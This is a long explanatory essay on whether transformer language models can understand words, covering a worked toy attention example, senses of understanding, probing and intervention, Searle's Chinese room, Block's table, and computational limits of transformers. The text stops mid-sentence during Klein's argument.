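# Can a language model's geometric computation amount to understanding words?

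## How a transformer answers a question, and what "understanding" can mean

A large language model is a computer program that continues the text it is given. People use such programs to answer questions, translate, write software and hold conversations. Almost all of them use a design called the transformer, which Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017) introduced for machine translation in *Attention Is All You Need*. A transformer turns its input into lists of numbers, called vectors, performs a long series of arithmetic operations on them, and turns the result back into text. Philosophers and computer scientists disagree about whether anything that works this way can understand words. They disagree partly about what the arithmetic achieves, but much of the disagreement arises because people mean different things by "understand". In *On the Semantics of Large Language Models*, Schüle (2024)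 doubts that anyone can say what the models understand without first considering what understanding is.

A vector of two numbers represents a point on a sheet of paper, or an arrow from the centre of the sheet to that point. A vector of three numbers represents a point in a room. The vectors in the 2017 transformer had 512 numbers each, and in large models they can have tens of thousands. Nobody can picture such a space, but the formulas for length, distance and angle work the same way however many numbers there are. The AI researcher François Chollet therefore describes a whole neural network as a chain of geometric transformations.

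### One question, step by step

Suppose a transformer is given the unfinished sentence "The capital of France is". A chat program would more likely get "What is the capital of France?", but it works the same way. The program first splits the text into tokens, the words or pieces of words that serve as its units. Here every word is one token. Rarer words are split into pieces, and not where a linguist would split them. *Understanding Large Language Models* (Keller and Eisenmann, 2026) gives the example of "unhappiness", which a common tokenizer splits into "un", "h" and "appiness" and replaces with the numbers 359, 71 and 66291. Each number is only a label, used to look up one vector, the token's embedding, in a long table. The program then adds a code for the token's place in the sentence.

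The numbers in that table, and in the other tables the program multiplies its vectors by, are called parameters. They start out random and are adjusted by training, not set by hand. The program predicts the next word in a huge stock of text, trillions of times. After each attempt, according to Quanta Magazine's *Why Language Models Are So Hard To Understand*, a separate algorithm adjusts the parameters to make the correct answer slightly more likely. Chat models usually get further training, in which people's ratings of the outputs guide the adjustments.

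The embedding step produces five vectors, one for each position in the sentence, which then pass through a stack of layers. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call the running total at a position the residual stream. The stream does no processing itself. Each layer reads from it and adds to it, so whatever one layer adds stays available to all later layers unless something cancels it out. The layers alternate between attention and feed-forward, and GPT-3, an OpenAI model from 2020, has 96 of each.

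Attention is the only step that moves information from one position to another. Elhage and colleagues point out that a model with no layers would have only the word "is" to predict from at the end of the sentence, so it could at best reproduce how often each word follows "is" in general. Attention also adjusts a word's vector to fit the surrounding words. In Keller and Eisenmann's example, the vector for "bat" may start with features of both the animal and the sports equipment, then lose the animal features if "baseball" came earlier.

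To do this, an attention layer multiplies the running vector at each position by three learned tables (matrices) and so gets three new vectors, which go by the names of query, key and value. The match between the query at one position and the key at another fixes how much the second position contributes to the first. The value is what it contributes. Vaswani and colleagues write the operation as

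$$\text{Attention}(Q,K,V)=\text{softmax}\left(\frac{QK^{T}}{\sqrt{d_k}}\right)V$$

where $Q$, $K$ and $V$ hold the queries, keys and values of all positions, one to a row, and $d_k$ is how many numbers a key has. The product $QK^{T}$ contains the dot product of every query with every key: multiply the matching entries and add up. A dot product equals the lengths of the two arrows times the cosine of the angle between them, so it is large when they point the same way, zero when they stand at right angles and negative when they point apart. Softmax raises $e$ to the power of each score and divides by the total, which turns any set of scores into positive weights that add up to one. The division by $\sqrt{d_k}$ is there because dot products tend to grow with the number of entries, and very large scores would push softmax to a point where training has almost no slope left to follow.

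Now work it through for the last position, with invented two-number vectors, leaving out "The" and "of". Let the query at "is" be (2, 1). Let the keys be (0, 1) for "capital", (2, 0) for "France" and (−1, 1) for "is" itself. The dot products are 1, 4 and −1. Dividing by $\sqrt{2}$ gives 0.71, 2.83 and −0.71, and softmax turns these into weights of 0.104, 0.870 and 0.025. "France" gets most of the weight because its key is long and lies only 27 degrees from the query, whereas the key of "capital" lies 63 degrees away and that of "is" 108. If the three values are (4, 0), (1, 3) and (0, 0), the output is

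$$0.104\,(4,0)+0.870\,(1,3)+0.025\,(0,0)\approx(1.29,\;2.61)$$

Plotted on a plane, the three values are the corners of a triangle, and the output is a point inside it, close to the "France" corner. The layer adds the output to the running vector. If the running vector at "is" was (1, 1), it becomes (2.29, 3.61).

Real attention layers run many such operations in parallel. The 2017 model had eight of these "heads", each working on vectors of 64 numbers. The layers also stop each position from drawing on later ones, because the later words don't exist yet when the model is predicting. They also rescale vectors, which the example ignores.

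The feed-forward layer works on each position separately. In the 2017 version its formula is

$$\text{FFN}(x)=\max(0,\;xW_1+b_1)\,W_2+b_2$$

The first matrix expands the vector from 512 numbers to 2048, the maximum sets the negative ones to zero, and the second matrix reduces the result to 512 numbers again. Without the maximum, the two matrices would be equivalent to a single one. Geometrically, the maximum is a fold that flattens whatever lies on one side of a line and leaves the other side unchanged.

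To continue the example, suppose the feed-forward layer has just one number in the middle, $\max(0,\,x_1+x_2-5)$. For (1, 1), the running vector before attention, this number is zero, so the layer would have added nothing. For (2.29, 3.61), it is 0.90. If the second matrix multiplies it by (−1, 2), the layer adds (−0.90, 1.80) and the running vector becomes (1.39, 5.41). Learned facts can enter the running vector in this way. Beckmann and Queloz (2025), in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, describe feed-forward layers as adding associated information once some pattern is strong enough, for instance "in San Francisco" once the vector points far enough towards "Golden Gate Bridge". In trained models, this recall seems to happen mostly at the position of the subject (here "France"), and attention then carries the result to the end of the sentence. The example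 therefore places the recall a little late.

After the last layer, the program scores every token in its vocabulary by taking the dot product of the final vector with that token's vector. Suppose the vocabulary has three tokens: "Paris" with the vector (0, 1), "Lyon" with (0.5, 0.5) and "a" with (1, 0). Their scores are 5.41, 3.40 and 1.39, which softmax converts into probabilities of 87 per cent for "Paris", 12 per cent for "Lyon" and under 2 per cent for "a". The same calculation can be applied to the vector at any earlier stage. The starting vector (1, 1) gives each token a probability of one third. The probability of "Paris" rises to 56 per cent after attention and to 87 per cent after the feed-forward layer. Researchers use this technique, called the logit lens, to read the intermediate predictions of real models.

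The program then draws a token from the likely ones ("Lyon" would come up now and then), appends it to the text, and runs the whole computation again on "The capital of France is Paris" to get the token after that. In symbols, a model that works this way gives a text of $T$ tokens the probability

$$P(x_1,\dots,x_T)=\prod_{t=1}^{T}P(x_t\mid x_1,\dots,x_{t-1})$$

So-called reasoning models use the same loop to write out a stretch of working before they answer.

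Elhage and colleagues note that if one rotated every running vector, and rotated the matrices that interact with them to match, the model would behave exactly as before. In the toy example, "Paris" would still get 87 per cent. The first number in a vector therefore means nothing on its own. The rotation preserves how the vectors lie relative to one another and to the matrices, so researchers look for directions. They use the word "feature" for a direction, or other structure in the space, that corresponds to some property of the input.

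### Four things "understanding" can mean

Suppose the program prints "Paris". Whether it has understood the question depends on which of at least four things one is asking for.

Functional understanding is the ability to use information correctly across new tasks and wordings. A system that can complete the sentence about France but cannot say which country's capital a traveller arriving in Paris has reached has little functional understanding. Representational understanding means having internal states that capture how the things being discussed relate to one another, such as that Paris is in France and France borders Spain. Referential understanding requires that words be about things in the world, so that "Paris" refers to a city and is not merely associated with "France", "Seine" and "Louvre". Experiential understanding involves conscious experience or bodily interaction with the world,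 such as walking through Paris in the rain.

Yetman (2025), in *Representation in large language models*, explains his account of representation with a map of Toronto, and the same city can show how the four senses of understanding differ. A navigation device could store a complete and accurate street map but have a faulty route-finder that turns every left into a right. Its stored streets would be related to one another as Toronto's streets are, but its directions would be useless. The device would have representational understanding without functional understanding. Yetman makes a similar point about a driver who holds the compass the wrong way round and so consistently gets lost, even though the map still represents the city.

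Instead of a map, the device could use an enormous table that lists a route for every possible request in every possible wording. Its directions would be perfect, but nothing inside it would be laid out like a city. The philosopher Ned Block imagined a conversational machine that works this way, now called Blockhead. It would have functional understanding without representational understanding. The example is fairly artificial because a real table has a limited number of entries. A multiplication table that stops at 12 × 12 has no answer for 13 × 12, so people who suspect a model of looking things up test it on cases it cannot have encountered before.

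Or suppose a game designer draws the street plan of an invented city and, by coincidence, it matches Toronto street for street, names included. A working navigation device loaded with the plan would get a driver from Union Station to the Eaton Centre. But it is hard to argue that the plan is *about* Toronto, since Toronto had no part in its making. If being about something depends on history, the device has functional and representational understanding but not referential understanding. A visitor who has only overheard the name "Eaton Centre" is in the opposite position. The visitor can ask where it is, and the question is about the right building, even though the visitor couldn't find or describe it.

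There is no reason to think that any of these devices has any experience of what Yonge Street is like in January. A baby carried along it on a parent's back may have some, even without a map.

Writers on language models usually consider only one or two of these senses. Beckmann and Queloz start from the idea that to understand is to grasp connections, and they distinguish grasping concepts, facts and principles, all of which fall under the representational and functional senses. Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023), in *The Vector Grounding Problem*, argue that some models' internal states do refer to the world, but expressly leave aside whether the models understand anything. *Meaning and understanding in large language models* (2023) questions the value of successful grounding (the connection between a symbol and the thing it is about) if it is not evidence of understanding. The objection is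 reasonable, but Coelho Mollo and Millière may have been careful because one can refer to a thing while understanding almost nothing about it, as the visitor with the overheard name does.

### Telling a representation from a correlate

In machine learning, people often call any internal vector a "representation". In that sense, every transformer has representations and there is nothing to investigate. *Use and usability* (Baker, Lange and colleagues, 2026) sorts uses of the term by how much they require. The least demanding requires only that a state carry information about something, so a person's heart rate represents their excitement, and green leaves represent past sunlight. A stricter one requires that the information be relevant to the system's goals or in a form the system could use, and the strictest requires that the system actually use it.

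"Carries information" has an exact meaning here. The mutual information between an internal state $R$ and a feature $z$ of the world or the text is

$$I(R;z)=H(z)-H(z\mid R)$$

where $H(z)$ is the entropy of $z$, its average uncertainty, and $H(z\mid R)$ is the uncertainty that remains once one knows $R$. Say that half the texts fed to a model mention France. Whether a given text does so is then uncertain by one bit. If some internal state lets an observer tell correctly nine times in ten, with errors equally common both ways, 0.47 bits of uncertainty remain and the state carries 0.53 bits of information. The formula gives the same result with $R$ and $z$ exchanged, which already shows that information cannot be the whole of representation. Fire carries exactly as much information about smoke as smoke does about fire, and nobody would say that the fire represents the smoke.

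Researchers train a probe to find out what information a model's activations (the numbers it computes while processing a text) contain. They run many texts through the model, record the vectors at some layer, label each text for the property being studied, and fit a small classifier, the probe, that predicts the label from the vector. If the probe also predicts well on new texts, the vectors contain information about the property. Harding explains in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing* that a probe's success guarantees a certain minimum of mutual information between the two.

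Researchers mostly use simple probes, because a powerful probe may do computation that is then mistaken for the model's own. A linear probe, the most common kind, measures little more than how far a vector lies along some direction. Baker and colleagues observe that the signals leaving the retina already contain the identity of the object in view, in the sense that an elaborate enough decoder could extract it. An encrypted file contains its text in the same sense. Conversely, a probe may fail even when the model contains the information, because the information is in some other format.

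A probe can detect a property perfectly even if the model never uses it. Suppose the vectors in the toy example had a third number that equals 1 whenever the text has mentioned a country. If every later matrix multiplied that number by zero, a probe could still read it without error, but the model would give the same answers without it. *Probing the Probing Paradigm* (2020) warns that real models can also encode linguistic properties incidentally, when their task doesn't require them. *Probing Classifiers* (2021), a survey of the method, notes that people have drawn many different conclusions from good probe scores.

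Researchers settle the matter by intervening. They change the activations, let the rest of the computation run, and see whether the output changes as they predicted. In the toy example, setting the value at "France" to (0, 0) lowers the probability of "Paris" from 87 per cent to 27, below that of "a". Changing the idle third number to any value has no effect. In a real model, researchers can erase the information about a property, push the running vector along a feature's direction (called steering), or record the activations from one text and paste them into the run of another. For instance, they can paste activations from "The capital of Germany is" into the sentence about France and see whether the model outputs "Berlin".

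The words "as they predicted" matter in that description because damaging a model at random also changes its output. Yetman requires that the system use the information in a way that fits its content. In Yetman's example, a map that can only be used to soak up spilled milk fails this test. So if researchers replace a supposed "France" state with the state for another country, the model's output about capitals, languages and borders should change to fit the new country, and its spelling should stay the same. Harding explains that this is hard to arrange because the same vector carries many properties at once. An attempt to erase whether a noun is singular, for example, may also disturb the information about which noun the verb belongs to. If switching off a part of the model changes nothing, that doesn't show the part was unused, since other components sometimes take over its function.

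A representation must also be capable of being wrong, and neither probes nor interventions establish this by themselves. *Is there a future for AI without representation?* (2025) compares a thermometer with a rock. Both convey information, in the sense of whatever one can learn from their causal history, and information of that sort is always true. But the thermometer also has the function of indicating temperature, so its reading can be false. (Whether it represents temperature in its own right or only for the person who reads it is a further, awkward question.) Baker and colleagues make the same point with people who see faces in electric sockets. Suppose a patch of the brain responds to sockets exactly as it does to faces. Its activity reliably carries the information "face or socket", so its response to a socket is an error only relative to a function, such as spotting other people.

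Harding lists three criteria for saying that a pattern of activations represents a property: it carries information about the property, the system uses that information for its task, and the pattern could misrepresent the property. In Harding's example, a model wrongly rejects "John danced waltzes across the room" as ungrammatical. A researcher might propose that the model classified "waltzes" as a verb, but this explains the error only if some internal state has the function of tracking parts of speech and was wrong in this case. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) applies the same criteria to a network that compares pairs of items. A component that should track whether two items are the same can represent different items as the same, which helps explain a wrong answer.

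Yetman accepts the first two criteria in substance but leaves out the third, because he thinks it rests on the mistaken idea that correct representation explains success and misrepresentation explains failure. A driver who stays on Toronto's highways can navigate with a map that gets the highways right and everything else wrong. This is a fair objection to treating error as a diagnostic test, but it does not show that a state could represent France without the possibility of misrepresenting it. The highway example itself depends on our being able to call most of the map incorrect.

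### Where a standard of correctness could come from

Two families of philosophical theory stand behind these criteria. According to functional role accounts, a state's meaning depends on which inputs cause it, which other states it leads to, and what output results. Daniel Dennett wrote in 1978 that the content of an information-bearing state "is and must be a function of its function in the system". On this view, a "bachelor" state gets its content partly from its links to "man" and "unmarried". The approach suits transformers well because interventions measure precisely such roles. Its weakness is that roles inside a model connect states to other states. Harding notes that to explain content about the world beyond the text, one must either add a separate account of reference or let the roles extend outside the model.

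In the other family, teleosemantics, what a state represents depends on its history. A heart has the function of pumping because pumping by earlier hearts led to more hearts. Similarly, a state has the function of indicating a predator if it persists because indicating predators helped, and it misrepresents when it occurs with no predator present. In a later summary of their argument, Coelho Mollo and Millière count learning and training as selection, alongside biological evolution. Training keeps internal states that improve the model's performance, and if a state improved performance *because* it carried information about France, then carrying that information is its function.

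For language models, it is hard to say which kind of performance training selects for. Next-token training scores each prediction against the text. If a sentence in the training data read "The capital of France is Lyon", then "Lyon" was the right prediction there and "Paris" was an error. When people later rate the model's answers for accuracy, their ratings indirectly score those answers against the facts about France.

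## The argument that geometric operations cannot understand

The question of what a model's internal states have the function of tracking matters only if a chain of arithmetic can amount to understanding. François Chollet thinks it cannot, or at least not to understanding of a human kind. Chollet wrote Keras, a popular library for building neural networks, and created ARC-AGI, a collection of visual puzzles that tests how machines handle unfamiliar problems. He published the argument in a 2017 Keras Blog post, *The limitations of deep learning*. Much of it reappears, some of it word for word, in the 2025 edition of Chollet and Watson's textbook *Deep Learning with Python*.

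### The paper ball

Chollet compares a network to a person uncrumpling a ball of paper. The sheet corresponds to the data, and each movement of the hands corresponds to a layer of the network. Suppose the sheet shows pictures of cats on its left half and dogs on its right. When the sheet is crumpled, the cats and dogs are pressed together and no straight cut separates them. Each movement undoes a fold or two, and once the sheet is flat, a single straight cut separates them.

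The comparison assumes that real data lie on something like a sheet. *Deep Learning with Python* uses handwritten digits as its example. There are $256^{784}$ possible greyscale images of 28 by 28 pixels with 256 shades per pixel, and hardly any of them look like digits. The few that do are connected, so one can morph a 3 into an 8 in tiny steps through images that all still look roughly like digits. Mathematicians call such a connected, sheet-like region a manifold, and the textbook extends the idea to faces, voices and natural language. Training bends a smooth surface until it runs close to the examples, and the network then interpolates, treating a new input according to where it lies between them. The surface has to be smooth because training calculates how a tiny change in each parameter would change the error, which is impossible for a function full of jumps.

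Written out as premises, Chollet's argument goes like this:

1. A trained network is a fixed chain of continuous geometric transformations.
2. Such a chain can only interpolate between the examples that trained it.
3. So it copes with new inputs only where they resemble those examples.
4. Understanding requires coping with situations that differ radically from past experience. Chollet's name for this is "extreme generalization".
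5. Human concepts rest on the experience of having a body and senses, which a network lacks.
6. Therefore a network does not understand its inputs, at least not in any human sense.

There are three arguments here. The argument from mechanism goes directly from premise 1 to the conclusion, on the grounds that moving points around a space is the wrong sort of process to be understanding. The argument from limited generalisation uses premises 2 to 4 and depends on how networks actually perform. The argument from missing experience needs only premise 5, and it would apply equally to a computer that used no geometry. A robot might have all the relevant senses and still run on a chain of geometric transformations.

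Chollet's evidence on generalisation has shifted. In 2017 he argued that a network would need thousands or millions of trial launches to learn to land a rocket on the moon, whereas engineers can work out the physics and succeed in a few attempts. He also argued that no network could learn to program, however much data it had, but models now program routinely. *Deep Learning with Python* reports that language models grew about 50,000-fold between 2019 and 2025 while their scores on the first ARC-AGI puzzles rose only from 0 to around 10 per cent. But in December 2024, OpenAI's o3 scored 76 per cent at about $200 a puzzle, and 88 per cent at over $20,000 a puzzle. Chollet saw in this the first signs of "genuine fluid intelligence", though he considered it closer to cracking a code with a supercomputer than to nimble thought.

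This concession is awkward for the argument because o3, though a reasoning model, is still a transformer. If it can solve puzzles unlike its training examples, premise 2 is false of a transformer that runs in a loop, even if it holds for a single pass. We need experiments to find out how far such generalisation extends, but the argument from mechanism is supposed to settle the question without any.

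### Searle's room

Masley (2026), in *Why I believe current AI models can really think and understand*, observes that people who deny that AI can "really think" tend to conclude that a model that is "just linear algebra" cannot plan, discover anything new, or reason through an unfamiliar case. But why should linear algebra rule these out? Klein (2025), in *What do Language Models Model?*, doubts that transformers process language as people do, yet he calls this kind of argument "too cheap". By the same standard, a computer doesn't do linear algebra either, because it only operates logic gates, and people only move chemicals around.

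The philosopher John Searle offered a better reason in 1980. He was responding to Roger Schank's group at Yale, whose programs answered questions about simple stories, such as a visit to a restaurant. Some researchers said the programs literally understood the stories. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument* describes Searle's thought experiment and the main replies to it. In the experiment, Searle himself takes the computer's place.

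Searle imagines himself locked in a room with boxes of Chinese characters, which he can't read, and a rulebook in English. People outside push questions in Chinese under the door. He finds the same shapes in the book, follows the instructions and pushes other characters back out. The rules are so good that the people outside take him for a Chinese speaker, but he doesn't understand a word of Chinese. Searle argues that a computer running these rules as a program has nothing that he lacks, so running the program cannot be what makes anything understand Chinese.

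Searle later generalized the argument. He argued that programs are purely formal, meaning that they respond to the shapes of symbols (syntax) and not to what the symbols mean. Minds have contents, or semantics. Syntax is not enough for semantics, so a program is not enough for a mind. The Chinese room is meant to support the premise that syntax is not enough for semantics.

The argument doesn't depend on what kind of rules the book contains. Searle could work through a transformer with pencil and paper. He would take the dot product of (2, 1) and (2, 0) and write down 4 without learning that the number had anything to do with France. GPT-3 uses nearly all of its 175 billion parameters for every token, so at one multiplication a second, a single token would take him about 5,500 years. Several critics think this slowness makes our intuition about the room unreliable. The philosophers Paul and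 Patricia Churchland compare it to a dark room in which someone waves a magnet and no light appears, even though light consists of electromagnetic waves. Tim Maudlin replies that slowness alone doesn't prevent thinking. That seems right, but we have no experience of conversations in which one word takes longer than recorded history, so there is little reason to trust our intuitions about them.

The most common objection to Searle is the systems reply. Its defenders concede that the man understands nothing, but argue that he is only one part of a system. The system also includes the rulebook, the boxes of characters and the notes, and as a whole it may understand. Searle answers that the man could memorise the rulebook and do every step in his head. He would then be the whole system, and he still wouldn't know what the Chinese word for "hamburger" means.

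His answer works only if people must understand everything that any process in their heads understands. Jack Copeland questions this by pointing out that modules in our brains solve tensor equations so that we can catch a cricket ball, even though few cricketers can solve such equations themselves. David Cole and Ned Block argue that a man who memorised the rules would be more like two people in one head.

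The virtual-mind reply holds that if anyone understands the Chinese questions, it is a distinct agent that the running program creates, much as one games console can run a character who speaks only Chinese and another who speaks only English. If someone asks in Chinese "How tall are you?" or "What did you have for breakfast?", the answer will not give Searle's height or breakfast, because his beliefs and memories play no part in it. Cole adds the case of a program that answers in both Chinese and Korean, with different memories in each language, and whose Korean answers include a denial of knowing any Chinese. Neither set of traits could belong to the man in the room.

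Maudlin thought Searle had no adequate answer to this. The physicist Roger Penrose, who takes Searle's side, finds it very implausible that people's calculations could produce a disembodied understanding without affecting their own awareness at all. Perhaps it is, but Searle was not trying to show that it was implausible. The replies block his step from "I don't understand Chinese" to "nothing here does", but they do not show that a running program understands anything. Anyone who believes it does still needs other evidence.

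### Brains, rain and chess

Mathematics can also describe brains. The Churchlands go further and regard the brain itself as a system that transforms vectors. If they are right, and transforming vectors rules out understanding, then people don't understand anything either.

Searle discussed a version of this objection in which the program copies every nerve firing in the brain of a native Chinese speaker. In his reply, the man in the room operates water pipes and valves arranged like the speaker's neurons, following a list of which valves to open. Searle takes it as obvious that there is still no understanding. In his view, a simulation reproduces the formal pattern of the brain's activity but lacks the brain's causal powers, just as a simulated rainstorm doesn't make anyone wet.

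Rain may be the wrong comparison. Although a simulated storm is not wet, a simulated pocket calculator gives real sums. Alan Turing wrote a chess program for a "paper machine", meaning a person who follows written instructions and need not know the game. Somebody who loses to that machine has, on the face of it, lost a game of chess. If understanding consists in processing information in a certain way, a good enough simulation would have it. Searle holds instead that brain tissue produces understanding as glands produce milk. If so, a simulation would no more produce understanding than a simulated storm produces rain. His pipes example encourages readers to share this view but doesn't establish it.

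Zenon Pylyshyn challenged that view with a thought experiment in which a person's neurons are replaced one at a time with chips that have the same inputs and outputs. The person goes on talking exactly as before, but on Searle's view the words must eventually stop meaning anything. Friends could not notice the change, and it is unclear whether the speaker could. Searle never specified which powers of the brain the chips would lack. By 2010 he was describing his conclusion as one about consciousness as well as meaning, so the understanding he thought would disappear may be experiential.

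Even if Searle is right about causal powers, his view does not support the argument from mechanism, because those powers have nothing to do with geometry. A transformer would lack them for the same reason a program that sorts a telephone directory would. If he is wrong about them, moving vectors around is still no obstacle to understanding.

### Symbols that have neighbours

Robert Wright, in Nonzero's *Yes, AIs ‘understand’ things*, argues that language models have the semantics that Searle said computers lack. The characters in Searle's room are arbitrary shapes, whereas a language model gives each word a position relative to other words. Wright illustrates this with a map whose two axes show how deadly and how fast an animal is. A rattlesnake is at (8, 3), a tiger at (10, 10) and a scorpion at (5, 2), so the rattlesnake is 3.2 units from the scorpion and 7.3 from the tiger. A real model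 has thousands of axes, and "shoe" ends up closer to "boot" than to "tree". Wright says the model has semantics as well as syntax because the distances between words follow their meanings.

Kim, in *Understanding Is Not a Scalar*, makes a related point about the pull of the thought experiment. We picture a man leafing through a fixed book in which "mountain" and "river" bear no systematic relation to each other, and the picture does much of the persuading. Kim states what a learned representation adds as a condition:

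$$R_Z\big(f(w_i),f(w_j)\big)\approx R_W(w_i,w_j)$$

$w_i$ and $w_j$ are two things in the world, and $R_W$ measures how they are related (for example, how similar they are). $f$ gives the model's internal state for each thing, and $R_Z$ measures how those states are related. If the condition holds for tigers, scorpions and everything else, the relations between the model's internal states match the relations between things in the world. Kim adds that a system may track a structure without understanding it, as a thermostat tracks temperature.

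The contrast with 1980 is less sharp than Wright and Kim suggest. Schank's programs, which Searle had in mind, already represented relations between concepts through hand-written scripts of what happens in a restaurant. Language models are new in that the relations they represent are graded and produced by training.

A harder problem is that the labels "deadly" and "fast" come from Wright. Without them, (8, 3), (10, 10) and (5, 2) could just as well be three hotels rated for price and cleanliness, and the distances would be the same. With thousands of words and axes, a second reading that fits equally well is much harder to find, but the distances still only relate points to other points. Wright anticipates this objection. He has Searle complain that a map may put "apple" nearer to "banana" than to "bandana" without connecting it to any actual apple, and he answers that models with image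 recognition can pick out an apple through a phone's camera. Searle himself, responding to a similar suggestion about robots, said that a camera only supplies more symbols. Wright is right that vectors differ from Searle's characters, and the difference matters for representational understanding, but whether it gives the words something to be about is a separate question.

### Block's table

Some of Searle's critics argued that we know other people understand Chinese only by their behaviour, so the same evidence should be enough for computers. Block's conversational machine, which looks up its answers in an enormous table, is a reason to want more than behaviour.

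In 1981, Block described a machine that holds typed conversations by looking up its replies. Two parties can type only finitely many different conversations in an hour, so Block imagined a team of programmers storing every one in which the machine's side makes sense. When a person types something, the machine finds a stored conversation that begins exactly as the current one has and prints its next line. The machine would never say anything foolish, but every clever remark would come from the programmers, and Block concluded that the machine has no more intelligence than a toaster. If he is right, good answers are not enough for understanding, and it matters how a system arrives at them.

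Many people cite this against language models, but it counts equally against the argument from mechanism. A feed-forward layer can store a lookup table, with one hidden number for each listed input. The matrices are set so that each number rises above zero only for its own input, and the second matrix then writes out the stored answer. This network is a chain of geometric transformations, and so is one that calculates its answers by a general method. If understanding depends on whether a network looks up its answers or works them out, then calling its operations geometric doesn't settle whether it understands.

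No real model could be Block's machine, because a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about $10^{94}$ different texts of twenty tokens, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. Klein remarks that a table could trivially produce language of limited length, and that it is surprising how much smaller a device can do the same. A model that handles most twenty-token prompts must exploit some regularity in them.

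This leaves many possibilities between a table and a general method. In *Deep Learning with Python*, Chollet describes a language model as a database that can also produce what lies between its entries. On this account, a model asked to explain how to sort a list in the voice of a pirate retrieves knowledge about sorting and a stored routine for changing style, then applies the routine to the knowledge. Block's machine could not do this with a sentence missing from its table. Whether models generally work this way is an empirical question about what they learn in training, and the continuity of their operations does not settle it.

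### What continuous maps can compute

Chollet gives another reason to think that the mechanism limits understanding. He says that most programs cannot be expressed as a continuous morphing of one space into another. He means that either no network of practical size would do the task, or one exists but training would not find it.

Continuity by itself excludes very little. Take a lamp with three switches, each of which changes the lamp from on to off or back. The lamp is on when an odd number of switches are up. This is a discrete rule, and an awkward one for interpolation, because any two settings that differ in a single switch have opposite answers. Now let $s$ be the number of switches that are up, and consider

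$$f(s)=\max(0,s)-2\max(0,s-1)+2\max(0,s-2)$$

For $s$ = 0, 1, 2 and 3 this gives the correct values, 0, 1, 0 and 1. The function is a continuous zigzag line, and it uses only the operations of a feed-forward layer. Text also consists of separate tokens, and a continuous curve can pass through any finite set of separate points. In *Deep Learning with Python*, Chollet grants that a system could reason to some extent by embedding discrete programs in continuous manifolds, just as a polynomial with enough coefficients can fit any set of points. This concession means that premise 2 does not follow from premise 1, because a continuous map need not compute its output from an input's resemblance to its neighbours.

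Computer scientists have also built such programs into transformers by hand. Smolensky, Fernandez and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanisms of Symbol Processing for In-Context Learning in Transformer Networks*, describe a programming language called RASP, whose instructions correspond to attention and feed-forward layers, and a compiler that turns many RASP programs into the parameters of a working transformer. One program reverses a word. It lets every position see the whole word, unlike in a model that generates text. For "abcde", every position in the first layer attends equally to all five positions and averages a marker that is 1 at the first letter and 0 elsewhere, which gives 0.2. The feed-forward layer takes the reciprocal to get the length, 5, then subtracts 1 and the position's own number, counting from zero. This leaves 4, 3, 2, 1 and 0. In the second layer, each position attends only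 to the position with that number and copies its letter, which produces "edcba". The same program works for other words without any examples to interpolate between. RASP's inventors also wrote a program for sorting, which Chollet uses as an example of a discrete procedure that networks handle badly.

A transformer's fixed depth does limit what it can compute, though. William Merrill and Ashish Sabharwal proved in *The Parallelism Tradeoff* (2023) that a very restricted kind of circuit, with a fixed number of layers, can imitate one pass through a transformer. Each gate checks whether enough of its inputs are on, and the number of gates grows at most polynomially with the length of the text. The class of problems that such circuits can solve is called $\mathsf{TC}^0$. The proof assumes that the precision of the model's numbers grows only with the logarithm of the text's length, which is realistic.

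An example is tracking the order of five differently coloured cups in a row through a list of swaps, such as first with third, then second with fifth. If a widely held conjecture in complexity theory is true, no circuit of fixed depth and moderate size can compute the final order for lists of every length, so a transformer that has to answer at once will fail on some lists once they are long enough. But updating the order after each swap is easy, and a language model can write down each new order as it generates text.

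Merrill and Sabharwal worked out how much this helps in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (2024). If the number of intermediate tokens grows only with the logarithm of the input's length, the gain is slight. If it grows in proportion to the input, the transformer can do anything that a machine with a fixed, finite number of states can do, including the cups. And if it may grow polynomially, the problems that transformers can solve are exactly those in $\mathsf{P}$, the class that an ordinary computer can solve in polynomial time:

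$$\text{one pass}\subseteq\mathsf{TC}^0,\qquad\text{polynomially many intermediate tokens}=\mathsf{P}$$

The last two results require a slightly modified way of rescaling the vectors. With that change, a chain of geometric operations that can write down intermediate steps and read them back is no more limited than other computers on problems of this kind. Chollet remarks in the textbook that an older design, the recurrent network, escapes some limitations because it repeats its transformations inside a loop. A transformer that generates text also runs in a loop, carrying information, including discrete symbols, from one round to the next. "Static chain" is therefore a poor description of a model writing out a solution, though it is fair for a single pass.

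The theorems show what some setting of the parameters would make possible, but not which settings training finds, and Chollet's case is much stronger on this point. According to *Deep Learning with Python*, a network that learns from examples to sort five numbers needs a massive amount of data, still makes occasional mistakes, and has to start again for lists of ten. Chollet makes a similar objection about addition. The compiled transformers don't answer these objections, since people wrote their programs. But the objections are now about learning, and it takes experiments, rather than an argument from the nature of geometry, to show whether training ever arrives at an exact procedure.

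### Whether the residual stream has the wrong format

Klein offers a more careful argument from mechanism. He grants that transformers represent things and asks in what format. For Klein, a structure's format depends on what can be done to it and what stays the same afterward. A set has members but no order, so sorting it makes no sense. A list has an order, and a tree or graph has more structure still because it can link items that are far apart. Linguists since Noam Chomsky have held that sentences need this extra structure. In "the dog that chased the cats barks", for example, "barks" belongs with "dog", although "cats" is next to it. Klein argues that the residual stream is at most a list, and that transformers therefore do not process language the way people do.

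His evidence is two mathematical properties. Leave out the codes for word position and let every position attend to every other. If $X$ is the input, one row per token, $P$ shuffles the rows and $T$ is the transformer, then

$$T(PX)=P\,T(X)$$

The basic operations treat the text as an unordered collection of vectors, so shuffling the input only shuffles the output. *Deep Learning with Python* makes the same point about a translation model, saying that without position codes, one could scramble the words in every English sentence and get the same accuracy.

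Models that generate text also prevent each position from attending to later ones. In such a model, if $R_m$ is the residual stream after layer $m$ and the subscript $1{:}n$ picks out the first $n$ tokens,

$$R_m(X_{1:n})\approx R_m(X)_{1:n}$$

What the model computes for the start of a text doesn't depend on how the text continues. Klein compares "To fish, you need a rod" with "To fish, you are a giant". "Fish" is a verb in the first and a noun in the second, but a reader can tell which only from the later words. The model computes the same vectors at "fish" in both sentences and cannot go back and revise them. From this Klein infers that it cannot bind later words to earlier ones in a tree. He suggests that it instead calculates, many steps at a time, the states that a simple machine would pass through while producing such text word by word. Some machines don't allow such shortcuts, and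 the five cups are a standard example.

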